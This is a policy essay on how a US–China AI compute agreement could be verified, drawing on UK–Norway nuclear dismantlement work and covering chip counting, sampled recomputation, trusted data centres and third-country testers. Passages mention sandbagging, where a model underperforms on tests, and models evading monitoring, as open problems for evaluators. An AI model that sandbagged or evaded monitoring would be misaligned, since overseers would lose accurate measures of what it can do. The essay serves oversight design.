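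In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom still described the device as a research tool and warned that it would be difficult to use in a real inspection. It worked in the laboratory, but they had yet to work out how to interpret its results for unknown objects. The project ended the following year, when the researchers published the designs and code for others to use. The initialisation problem remained, because a green light can show that an object contains the right kind of plutonium but not that the object is a bomb.

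### Why Britain and the United States quarrelled

Britain began a separate, larger programme with the United States in 2000. A 1958 agreement lets the two countries share nuclear secrets, so they could try inspection methods that might reveal them. In 2001 they tested detectors on real warheads and warhead parts, according to a report by the US nuclear weapons agency (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2017).

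Britain and the United States ran an exercise in 2010 and 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) says the aim was to find out how two nuclear powers could verify each other's cuts. Britain played Avalonia, which was giving up a warhead, and the United States played Tachonia, which sent the monitors. They negotiated for 18 months. In November 2011, at the British weapons plant at Burghfield, they took apart a detailed mock-up that contained real nuclear material and fake explosives. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors formed a controlled boundary around the work, which the teams called a room within a room.

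The Americans and the British disagreed over who should check the equipment. The Americans assumed they could test it however they liked and did not expect to have to justify their decisions. The British wanted an equal say, since a botched test could make it look as if Britain had broken the treaty. The Americans found the British requests for explanations "intrusive and controlling", and their refusals made the British doubt that the Americans sincerely wanted to cooperate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which quotes Hauck and Russell on the dispute, concludes that confidence in such a process is easy to disrupt.

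Earlier visits had caused similar but smaller problems. When American visitors came to Burghfield in 2002, at first minor disagreements grew into mistrust. The British let selected staff answer questions in their own words, and no secrets came out. At an American plant in 2006, the hosts gave scripted answers to the questions they expected, and the British visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real employees.

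Norway and Britain are close allies and had nothing at stake in the result, yet they could still read bad faith into a request for an explanation. Washington and Beijing almost certainly would too. A neutral inspector would not remove the cause of this suspicion, because the host would still want to know what the inspector was doing to the equipment. The rules would have to set out in advance who may test the equipment, who may watch and who must give reasons.

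### The partnership with Sweden and the United States

In 2015 Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which is unrelated to the Quad that India belongs to. It brought together Britain's programme with Norway and its programme with the United States.

The four-country Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership held its first exercise, LETTERPRESS, in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. Earlier exercises had followed one weapon through dismantlement. LETTERPRESS focused on the stage before, when a warhead comes out of service and travels to the dismantlement plant (*Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD*, 2018). Inspectors also had to deal with warheads that were staying in service, which a real treaty would probably require. Participants used cases and containers from a retired British bomb.

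Plant sees signs of disagreement behind the scenes. The group first promised to publish a model verification protocol, which other countries might have adapted for a treaty. By 2018 it was promising only "model verification strategies". He suspects that the British and American governments preferred the vaguer wording, and notes that the group had not published a detailed report on LETTERPRESS.

The partnership has continued, and in 2024 about 40 people from the four countries took part in an exercise at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, according to DSA (2024), Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority. They tested whether continuous monitoring could show that a plant was not secretly making or maintaining weapons. Continuous monitoring is closer to what a cap on computation would require, because a data centre could begin a forbidden training run the day after inspectors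 left.

Norwegian experience was also useful in another dismantlement exercise, NuDiVe, which Germany and France sponsored at a German research centre. Steinar Høibråten, a Norwegian physicist who had presented results from the UK–Norway information barrier, led the inspectors. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* reports that he said the lessons of NuDiVe could not have come from desk work.

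### What carries over to AI

The British–Norwegian work is good evidence that a country can help design and carry out intrusive checks on a technology it does not have. Norwegian laboratories built one of the two prototypes, and the British found that the Norwegians challenged some long-standing opinions. Countries without a leading AI developer could contribute similarly.

Research into verification need not cost much. Plant estimates that Britain spent £2–3 million a year on all its research into verifying nuclear arms control, so the £10 million that Tom Milton wants for AI verification would have paid for three to five years of it. But Plant thinks this was too little to produce a practical capability. He thinks the partnership with Norway was valuable in its first years more because it existed than because of its technical results.

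No treaty forbids the United States or China to show a third country how its AI models work, so they could choose to reveal more than Britain could show Norway. An American company might, for instance, let inspectors learn how many chips a building holds but hide its training code. But Britain and Norway both accepted a clear legal limit on what could be revealed, whereas Washington, Beijing and the companies would have to negotiate one.

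The technical work may be harder for AI. Norway and Britain spent years on a small battery-powered device that they deliberately kept simple, and it was still not ready for real inspections. The equipment in an AI data centre is far more complicated and changes much faster. A cap on training runs would also have its own initialisation problem. A trusted device might confirm that a run stopped below 10²⁶ operations, but this would prove little if the operator had given it the records of a different run.

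None of this work shows that a rival would accept such an inspector. Norway and Britain were both founding members of NATO and wanted their project to succeed. Norwegian inspectors never examined a real warhead, and no treaty has used the methods. Sweden was outside NATO when it joined the partnership but has since become a member, so all four countries are now allies.

Britain discussed verification with China at least once, at the Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory in Mianyang around 2014. Britain took part as a fellow nuclear power. Plant found that almost nothing about the meeting was public except its location.

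## What checking an AI limit involves, and where a third party fits

Verifying a cap of 10²⁶ operations would involve four jobs: counting the chips each country has declared, looking for data centres it has not declared, confirming what the declared chips did, and testing the finished models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem in nearly the same way and warns that a government set on cheating would target the weakest check. A neutral inspector who did one job perfectly would therefore add little if nobody could do one of the others.

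| Job | Main evidence | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting declared chips | Chips in racks, factory sales records, cameras | Either rival or a third country; later, perhaps, the chips themselves |
| Finding undeclared data centres | Sales records, satellite images, intelligence, tips from staff | Mostly the rivals' own agencies |
| Confirming what declared chips did | Logs, network traffic, repeated calculations | A machine that both sides trust, with people to install and guard it |
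| Testing finished models | Results on tests the developer has not seen | Either rival or a third country, ideally inside such a machine |

### Counting the declared chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. This requires permission but no new technology.

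Chips might eventually report their location instead. A server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, and replies to several servers narrow the area down. This would spare both countries most of the visits and reveal only roughly where the chips are. But each chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and MIRI warns that current chips do not adequately protect these keys from a well-resourced attacker.

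American inspectors could count Chinese chips as well as Singaporean inspectors could, but a Singaporean team could report only the total and keep private anything else it saw, such as how the operator cools the building and connects the machines. Washington and Moscow monitored each other's missile factories without that protection.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so the supply is fairly easy to monitor, whereas a covert data centre may be hard to spot. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a secret project may not need a large building.

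Even a small gap in the records would matter. Suppose factories have delivered a million chips to a country and inspectors can find 970,000 of them. If the missing 30,000 all work, and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they could reach the cap in about 96 days. Some will have failed and been scrapped, so inspectors would want to see the failed chips too.

Intelligence agencies would do much of this work, which puts a third country at a disadvantage. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to share their raw intelligence with a neutral body, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as one drawback of such evidence that it is difficult for outsiders to check. A neutral team would be more useful once a suspicion had arisen and someone had to visit the site.

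A third party might also be a good place to send tips. Whistleblower programmes are among the few methods that governments could set up soon, although their success depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer would probably find it easier to report a hidden training run to an office in Geneva than to the United States, though the Chinese government might treat either as treason.

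### Confirming what the declared chips did

A data centre with 100,000 chips can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, more than twelve times the cap. It might use all of them to answer customers' questions, which the cap allows. The operator would log every job to show this. Verifiers would then check that the log was accurate and that the time left over was too short for a forbidden run.

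In this example they would have to account for at least 92% of the chips' time, because the remaining 8% would be enough for 10²⁶ operations. If the country had ten such data centres and could combine their spare time, they would have to account for more than 99%, and small errors in the log would matter a great deal.

Verifiers could learn something by measuring power use and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would catch a government trying to disguise its work. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips, such as by putting chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Chips training a very large model together may have to exchange terabytes of updates at every step, while a thousand-word answer takes up a few kilobytes. The slow links would therefore be enough for serving customers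 but would make a large training run extremely inefficient.

Inspectors could check these links without seeing any code, so a rival could do this job too, about as well as a neutral party. To get stronger evidence, inspectors would have to look at what the chips calculated. They would then be handling training data, code and the model itself, which companies and governments most want to protect.

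### Repeating a sample of the calculations

*Recomputation* means re-running sampled pieces of a declared AI workload to see whether the results match what the operator declared. Training is a long chain of calculations, and the same model, code and data should lead to nearly the same result each time. A check might go like this:

1. The operator divides the run into segments and saves the state of the model at the start and end of each one, along with the code and data.
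2. For each segment, the operator gives the verifier a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string calculated from the saved records. The string does not reveal the records, but anyone who later sees them can tell whether they have changed.
3. After the run, the verifier picks some segments at random.
4. The operator supplies the full records for those segments to a computer that both sides trust, which repeats the calculations and compares the results.

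Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁶ operations and cuts it into 30,000 equal segments, each of which takes about 83 seconds on 100,000 chips. The verifier recomputes 300 segments chosen at random. If 1% of the segments are false, each one chosen has a 99% chance of being accurate, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The 300 segments contain 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 1,000 chips would take about 29 days to repeat them. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 Nvidia H100s, 1,000 would cost around $31 million, which many governments could afford.

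If only 0.1% of the segments were false, the same sample would catch one just 26% of the time. Getting back to 95% would require recomputing about 3,000 segments, which takes ten times the computation.

The calculation assumes that the verifier chooses at random, and only after the operator has committed to its records. It also assumes that false segments always fail the check and honest ones always pass, which is optimistic. Chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Researchers still need better ways to recognise records fabricated to pass the check. Storage could also be a nuisance. If each saved state took 10 terabytes, an invented figure, 30,000 would fill 300 petabytes.

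Above all, recomputation tests only declared runs. A developer could get a perfect score while another run went on somewhere that nobody had declared.

### The Oxford scheme

The computer that repeats these calculations would hold some of the most valuable secrets in either country. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides would trust with those secrets "a tall order". The fullest plan for such infrastructure is in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, published in July 2025.

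One of the scheme's two parts is single-purpose verification hardware, which the two countries would install in their declared data centres. The devices would sit in the network and produce commitments for all traffic between machines, while the data itself stayed with the operator.

The other part is a *mutually verified data centre*, a computing facility that both rivals have checked and trust to run verification on confidential material. A Chinese operator, for example, would send it the encrypted records of a training run, and American verifiers would send their tests, also encrypted. The facility would use the earlier commitments to check that the records were genuine. It would then act as a large information barrier, running the tests, telling both governments the result and deleting everything else.

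Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices than in new features inside AI chips. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and new chips would take years to replace the old ones. Engineers from both countries could watch a simple device being made in an older factory, and developing it might take as little as several months of focused work. Some AI chips already have security features that let two parties run an agreed program on data neither wants to show the other. The scheme could use these features instead of the new devices, or use both as independent checks.

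The plan makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work. Harack and colleagues still think governments could verify rules for data centres after a few years of serious effort, though not today. For military computers whose location must stay secret, they suggest sealing the hardware in a shipping container after both sides have inspected it. The owner could then move the container anywhere while monitoring continued. They describe this idea as highly speculative.

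In this scheme, a third country's job is to provide the site. If the United States or China hosted the facility, the other would worry about the host's agencies getting at its records. Harack and colleagues think a neutral host might be one of the best options. American and Chinese staff would jointly control the inside, and nothing would normally go in or out unless both agreed. Each government might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building.

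The host would gain little power, because only the checks would run on its soil. With several such facilities in different countries, no single host could demand favours by threatening to close one. Washington and Beijing should therefore find it easier to accept a third country as a host than as an inspector. They would have to trust it not to storm the building, but would not have to rely on its judgement.

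The main weakness of such a facility is security. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that its security problems have no publicly known robust solutions, and that having two rivals check everything makes them harder to solve. They call developing the facility, or discovering that it can't work, "a major crux" for AI verification.

### The pilots of 2026

Two companies are testing parts of such a system. Amodo, the Sheffield company run by Tom Milton, is building a pilot for recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot combines devices that tap the network with DiFR, a technique for checking a model's outputs. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed with H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team has authority over the technical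 test plan and publishes its findings, including failures.

Amodo describes both projects as under way and gives no results for either. One rack is also a much smaller test than 100,000 chips would be, and a government could put more effort into deception than any test team. The pilots are still the right sort of work, because most of the methods described so far are largely theoretical.

A middle power could host Lucid's arrangement by letting American and Chinese teams attack the same equipment in a laboratory on its territory and publish what they found. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered whether joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, leak secrets or give a partner chances to do harm. They found that verification may be particularly well suited to cooperation. They note that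 in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. They also warn that a partner could plant a backdoor in jointly built equipment, which is a good reason for both sides to try to break it.

Amodo wants companies and governments to say which claims they most want to verify. For example, they might want to verify that a group of chips is used only to answer questions, or that a company is using a model that has passed certain tests. The choice affects what engineers should build, since some tools can check only one kind of claim. Their answers may also show that a cap on operations is the wrong thing to check.

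### Why a cap on operations is losing its force

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would not have restricted most of the company's new models.

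Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some Claude models took far fewer operations to train and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold it supported earlier in California.

Any fixed cap on training computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. If developers could get three times as much out of the same computation each year, then after three years a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would match one that had once needed 2.7 × 10²⁷.

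Governments could keep lowering the cap, but each reduction would make the checks harder. With a cap of 10²⁵ operations, verifiers would have to account for more than 99% of the chip time at a single 100,000-chip data centre. The 30,000 missing chips in the earlier example could exceed that cap in under ten days.

The news set off an argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. backslashN (2026) called it very bad for agreements that rely on verifying computation, in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models had probably taken more than 10²⁶ operations. He estimated that even a developer using the latest methods would need about that many to match one of them.

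Nesov's figures are an outsider's guesses, but they fit Anthropic's statement, which covers most but not all of its models. McCandlish also said that computing resources remain an important foundation for AI research. A cap could therefore still hold back the largest projects for now, but it is a much poorer guarantee that a model below the cap is harmless.

Another possible measure is *pretraining loss*, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed limits based partly on it. But developers can then improve a model a great deal through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Radar Digital reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Kaplan warned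 that a limit on pretraining alone might push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring other safety risks.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a different limit, on the share of a company's computation that goes into making AI more capable. Each company would log its jobs, classify them and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% ceiling from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

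The size of any one training run matters less under this plan, but someone has to decide which jobs count. Westover and Sheffield (2026) drafted a definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* and concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect one. They would rather count too much work than too little. An American auditor and a Chinese one could easily disagree about a doubtful job, and a machine could not settle the disagreement.

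### Testing the finished model

If computation is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, there is more reason to test the model itself. Anthropic now favours combining measures of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of AI development is done by AI. It wants independent evaluators to take part, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

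Scher and Thiergart identify the main difficulties with testing a rival's model. The testers need to know that they have the right model and not a weaker one. Each side also has to protect its secrets, including the tests, because a developer that has seen the questions can prepare the model for them. A mutually verified data centre could help with both problems by comparing the commitments for the model under test with those for the model in use, and by keeping the questions hidden from the developer.

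The third difficulty is that a neutral party could not fix a bad test. In 2026, MIRI held that AI capabilities were outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Harack and colleagues also list *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test, among the open problems.

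Limits on nuclear missiles were easier to check than limits on AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, two missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, and any trained expert could check the result against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Counting chips or recomputing a segment comes fairly close to the nuclear model, but a safety test depends far more on the judgement of whoever designs and interprets it.

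Testing is therefore the job where neutrality adds most. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

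An official in Beijing reading that report would have to take METR's word for much of it. When the evidence must stay secret, confidence in a verdict depends largely on trust in the people who reach it. A tester whom both governments considered neutral would therefore be more useful to them than an equally skilled American or Chinese one.

The two governments could instead bring their own tests to a trusted data centre and share only the results. That would work well if the results agreed, but if a model passed the American tests and failed the Chinese ones, the governments would again argue about whose tests were better.

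### If both sides trust the machine

Good enough hardware might make neutral inspectors unnecessary. If American and Chinese engineers have both checked the devices and the data centre, they don't need a Singaporean inspector to report the results. Unlike an inspector, a computer can also have its memory wiped. Harack and colleagues suggest that checks by capable rivals may be enough to show that each side is complying and that the verification tools are trustworthy. This is a serious objection to using a third party, because it would hold even if Washington and Beijing were happy to admit outsiders.

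The usual reply is that someone must still build the device, host it and rule on disputes. The need to build it is a weak argument for using a neutral party, since both rivals would take the device apart before trusting it, whoever made it.

A better argument for involving a third party is that it could host the checking. If the United States and China each hosted a facility for checking their own companies, with the other country's engineers inside, either host could block the engineers or seize the building. It would be most tempted to do so when the agreement was already in trouble. A neutral host could do the same, but would have much less to gain.

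The machine is least useful in disputes. Suppose that hardware faults cause mismatches in one of every thousand honest segments. A sample of 300 segments from an honest run would then contain at least one mismatch about 26% of the time, setting off a false alarm. Ignoring single mismatches would cut false alarms to about 4%, but it would also cut the chance of catching a run with 1% false segments from 95% to about 80%. A computer can apply either rule, but people have to choose one and decide what an alarm means.

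The Oxford scheme allows for human assessors when automated checks are inconclusive. They would work inside the mutually verified data centre, see only what the inspected country had agreed to show them, and report whether it had complied. Because they would remember what they saw, they might have to stay out of government and leading AI companies for several years afterwards. Harack and colleagues also consider having them live in isolation for years, but expect this to be unworkable in most cases. Engineers from a country without a leading AI developer would be sensible candidates, since any job restrictions would rule out fewer jobs for them at home.

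The US and China might prefer to handle disputes between themselves, as Washington and Moscow did under their nuclear treaties through joint commissions of their own officials. A commission with two equal sides can deadlock, but a third member from a neutral country could break the tie.

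## What middle powers could contribute: compute, testers and supply chains

A country can act as a broker with few chips or engineers, but it would need more of both to test models, repeat calculations or host a trusted data centre. Middle powers have far fewer chips than either rival. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It cites October 2025 figures from the research group Epoch AI, which show the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined.

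### Enough chips to check, too few to compete

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes Yoshua Bengio, argue that middle powers could build frontier models if they pooled their chips, researchers and data, though their paper is not about verification. They project that between 2025 and 2028 the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $500 million to about $6.6 billion, and the cost of the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion. They think that very few middle powers could afford to keep up alone, but that a group could.

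These projections simply extend past growth rates, and Abecassis and colleagues repeat Epoch AI's warning that the method has significant limitations. They cite one forecast of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. Their plan also assumes that members can keep buying advanced chips, many of which American companies sell.

The plan's timetable already looks optimistic. It depended on having five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. But the European Commission opened the tender for them only on 30 July 2026, according to Brookings. The Commission hopes to combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion from private investors, about $35 billion in all. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were expected to spend about 20 times as much, more than $700 billion, on capital projects in 2026 alone.

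In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that an allied project to build a frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to hold them. He allows another $65 billion for staff and $80 billion for subsidies and other payments to maintain public support. Leicht says his figures may be far off, but even a project at half the price would exceed anything these governments have planned.

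A verifier needs much less compute because it repeats only a sample of the work. In the earlier recomputation example, 1,000 chips costing about $31 million could recheck 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Leicht's project would cost roughly 16,000 times as much.

Checking everything the two countries declared would cost more but would still be feasible. Verifiers would need about 13,100 H100s to repeat 1% of the work done by the American and Chinese chips in Epoch AI's figures. These would cost around $410 million at 2025 prices, excluding buildings and electricity. Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter already has 24,000 comparable chips. Both countries have added chips since October 2025, so the cost would now be higher and would keep rising as they added more.

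Jupiter itself would be a poor choice, because scientists use it and neither rival has checked it. A new facility would be easier to inspect from the start, but it would need the right chips. Different chip designs can round numbers differently, so verifiers would probably want to repeat American runs on American chips and Chinese runs on Chinese chips, which would mean buying equipment from the two countries they were checking.

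### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain probably has more experience of testing frontier models than any other middle power. Its AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. It has hired research leaders who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October the government announced an extra £120 million, which is almost two years of that budget.

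In April 2026 the institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters reported that the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to evaluate their models. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from its work. She planned to cooperate on AI security with other middle powers, such as France, Germany and Canada, but said this should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

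The institute has also built Inspect, a free software framework for running tests on AI models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. Inspect could be one of Britain's most useful contributions to a required safety test. The code is public, so Chinese engineers could examine it, and two teams running the same test in the same way would have less to dispute if their results differed.

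But good tests can take a lot of computation. In July the institute warned that low-budget tests may understate how dangerous a model is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network in an hour might succeed given a week. Sampling reduces the computation needed to check a training run, but not the computation needed to test the finished model, so a poorly funded tester could pass a model whose dangers a better-funded one would find.

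The institute's experience also covers only part of what verification requires. Engineers who test whether a model can attack a computer network gain practice for safety tests, but they learn little about counting chips or spotting a disguised training run. Tom Milton's proposal for a verification team at the institute would start to fill that gap.

### Testers in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and say Britain often helped to set them up. Published figures on their staff and budgets are incomplete, but Britain's AI Security Institute appears to be unusually large. In an August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it calls itself the largest and best-funded team in the world working on the risks of advanced AI.

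The other likely members of a coalition have different strengths. In the table, the figures for Japan and South Korea come from Brookings.

| | What it could contribute | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | A safety institute, and engineers from Noetra, an AI project with 44 investors | Noetra's planned cluster depends on about 27,500 Nvidia chips |
| South Korea | Engineers who have built large models, including eight "notable" ones in 2025 | It has developers of its own who could use a rival's secrets |
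| Canada | A safety institute that shares information with Britain's | The institute began in 2024 with C$50 million for five years, roughly a tenth of Britain's yearly spending |
| Singapore | Experience with AI audits and certification | Its customers have mostly been companies, not rival governments |
| European Union | Legal power to demand access to general-purpose models on the European market | The power does not cover models that a developer keeps off that market |

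The European Union's power is the most unusual item in the table. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require both American and Chinese developers to provide access to their models for evaluation, and can fine those that refuse. But a developer can avoid this by not releasing a model in Europe, and a secret military model would never be on sale there. The Commission's role as a regulator is also to enforce European rules, which is a different job from reporting to Washington and Beijing on a deal between them.

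South Korea shows how technical skill and independence can conflict. Its science ministry counts eight notable South Korean models in 2025, a strong result for a country of its size when the United States had 59 and China had 35. Engineers who have trained such models would know where to look for falsified records, but they might also pass what they learned during inspections to their former employers.

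### Have any of them tested Chinese models?

Britain's AI Security Institute has measured the hacking abilities of two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Both Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the institute could test them without the developers' help. Its summary of the results does not mention any such help. It is unclear whether any middle power's institute has tested a Chinese model with the developer's cooperation.

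That cooperation would matter a great deal under an agreement that required a safety test before release, because testers would need the model while it was still secret. Britain has done such early testing with American companies. Its work on GLM and DeepSeek shows that its testers can handle Chinese models, but not whether a Chinese company would give them early access.

A joint test of an unreleased Chinese model would be a cheap way to find out, and Singapore might be an easier place to hold it than London.

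### Access that Washington can cut off

Britain's early access to American models also depends on permission. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the institute is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. Companies don't have to show it new models, report incidents to it or act when its assessment of a model's safety differs from their own. The committee wants to close these gaps, but notes that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

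The American government has shown how quickly foreigners can lose access to American AI models. In June 2026 an export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Leicht thinks the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and did not seriously consider the effect on its allies.

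An order based on nationality would also exclude a neutral inspector, such as a Singaporean engineer checking an American model. An agreement would therefore need a firm exemption in American law for inspectors. Otherwise, an official dealing with an unrelated emergency could unintentionally stop an inspection.

By July the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models, according to two unnamed people cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report. A White House official disputed part of this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

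In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until American agencies had reviewed them. Reuters, in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), reported that the reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

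The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

The interruption lasted only seventeen days, and the reversal suggests that Washington sees some value in British testing. A formal agreement could also make access an obligation rather than a favour. Until then, though, the institute has to maintain its skills, which it can do only if American companies keep sending it models. Testers who could lose access might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed an American developer, or at least Beijing might think so.

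### Finding and paying the inspectors

Middle powers seem to have plenty of AI researchers. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The team hopes that many of those abroad could be persuaded to return home for a project they believed in.

The number is less impressive than it sounds. It comes from Google Scholar's list of the most-cited people who label their field "machine learning", so it favours researchers with long publication records over engineers who have recently run secret training projects. It also counts a Canadian who has spent 20 years at a Californian company. Such a person might be an excellent inspector, but would first have to leave the company, and Beijing might reasonably doubt that they had cut all ties to it.

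Pay is a more immediate obstacle. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whereas senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also be harder to retain than chemical weapons inspectors, who have relatively few private employers to move to, because the job would teach them skills that AI companies want.

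A coalition could afford to pay inspectors more. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and an AI team of that size would cost between $50 million and $300 million a year at industry rates. Twenty governments sharing the cost equally would each pay at most $15 million a year. The salaries would be harder to justify to voters and other civil servants than to fund, because an inspector would earn several times as much as the prime minister.

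Many inspectors would not need such rare skills, because good technicians can count chips, check seals and guard a building. The highest salaries would go to the few people who design safety tests or decide whether an odd result comes from a faulty chip or a forged record. Britain has also recruited strong technical staff for less than companies pay, which suggests some people will accept lower pay for work they consider important.

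Keeping inspectors may be harder than hiring them. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses experienced staff as a result. An AI inspectorate might not keep its best people even that long. An inspector hoping for a job at OpenAI would also have a reason to be lenient with the company. Restrictions on later jobs, like those in the Oxford scheme, would reduce that risk, but the inspectorate would have to pay people enough to accept them.

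### What chip suppliers know

Middle powers are much stronger in the supply chain for AI chips than in AI itself. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. South Korean companies lead in the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and Japanese companies supply wafers, chemicals and production equipment. These industries give their governments information that could help verifiers find undeclared chips.

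Without supplier records, verifiers would depend heavily on what chip companies said they had made and sold. Suppose each AI chip needs eight stacks of fast memory, and a group of factories declares that it has made a million chips. If the memory companies delivered 8.8 million stacks to those factories, 800,000 are left over, enough for 100,000 more chips. Those chips could reach the cap in about a month. Some of the spare memory might be faulty or still in a warehouse, but the factories would have to show where it was.

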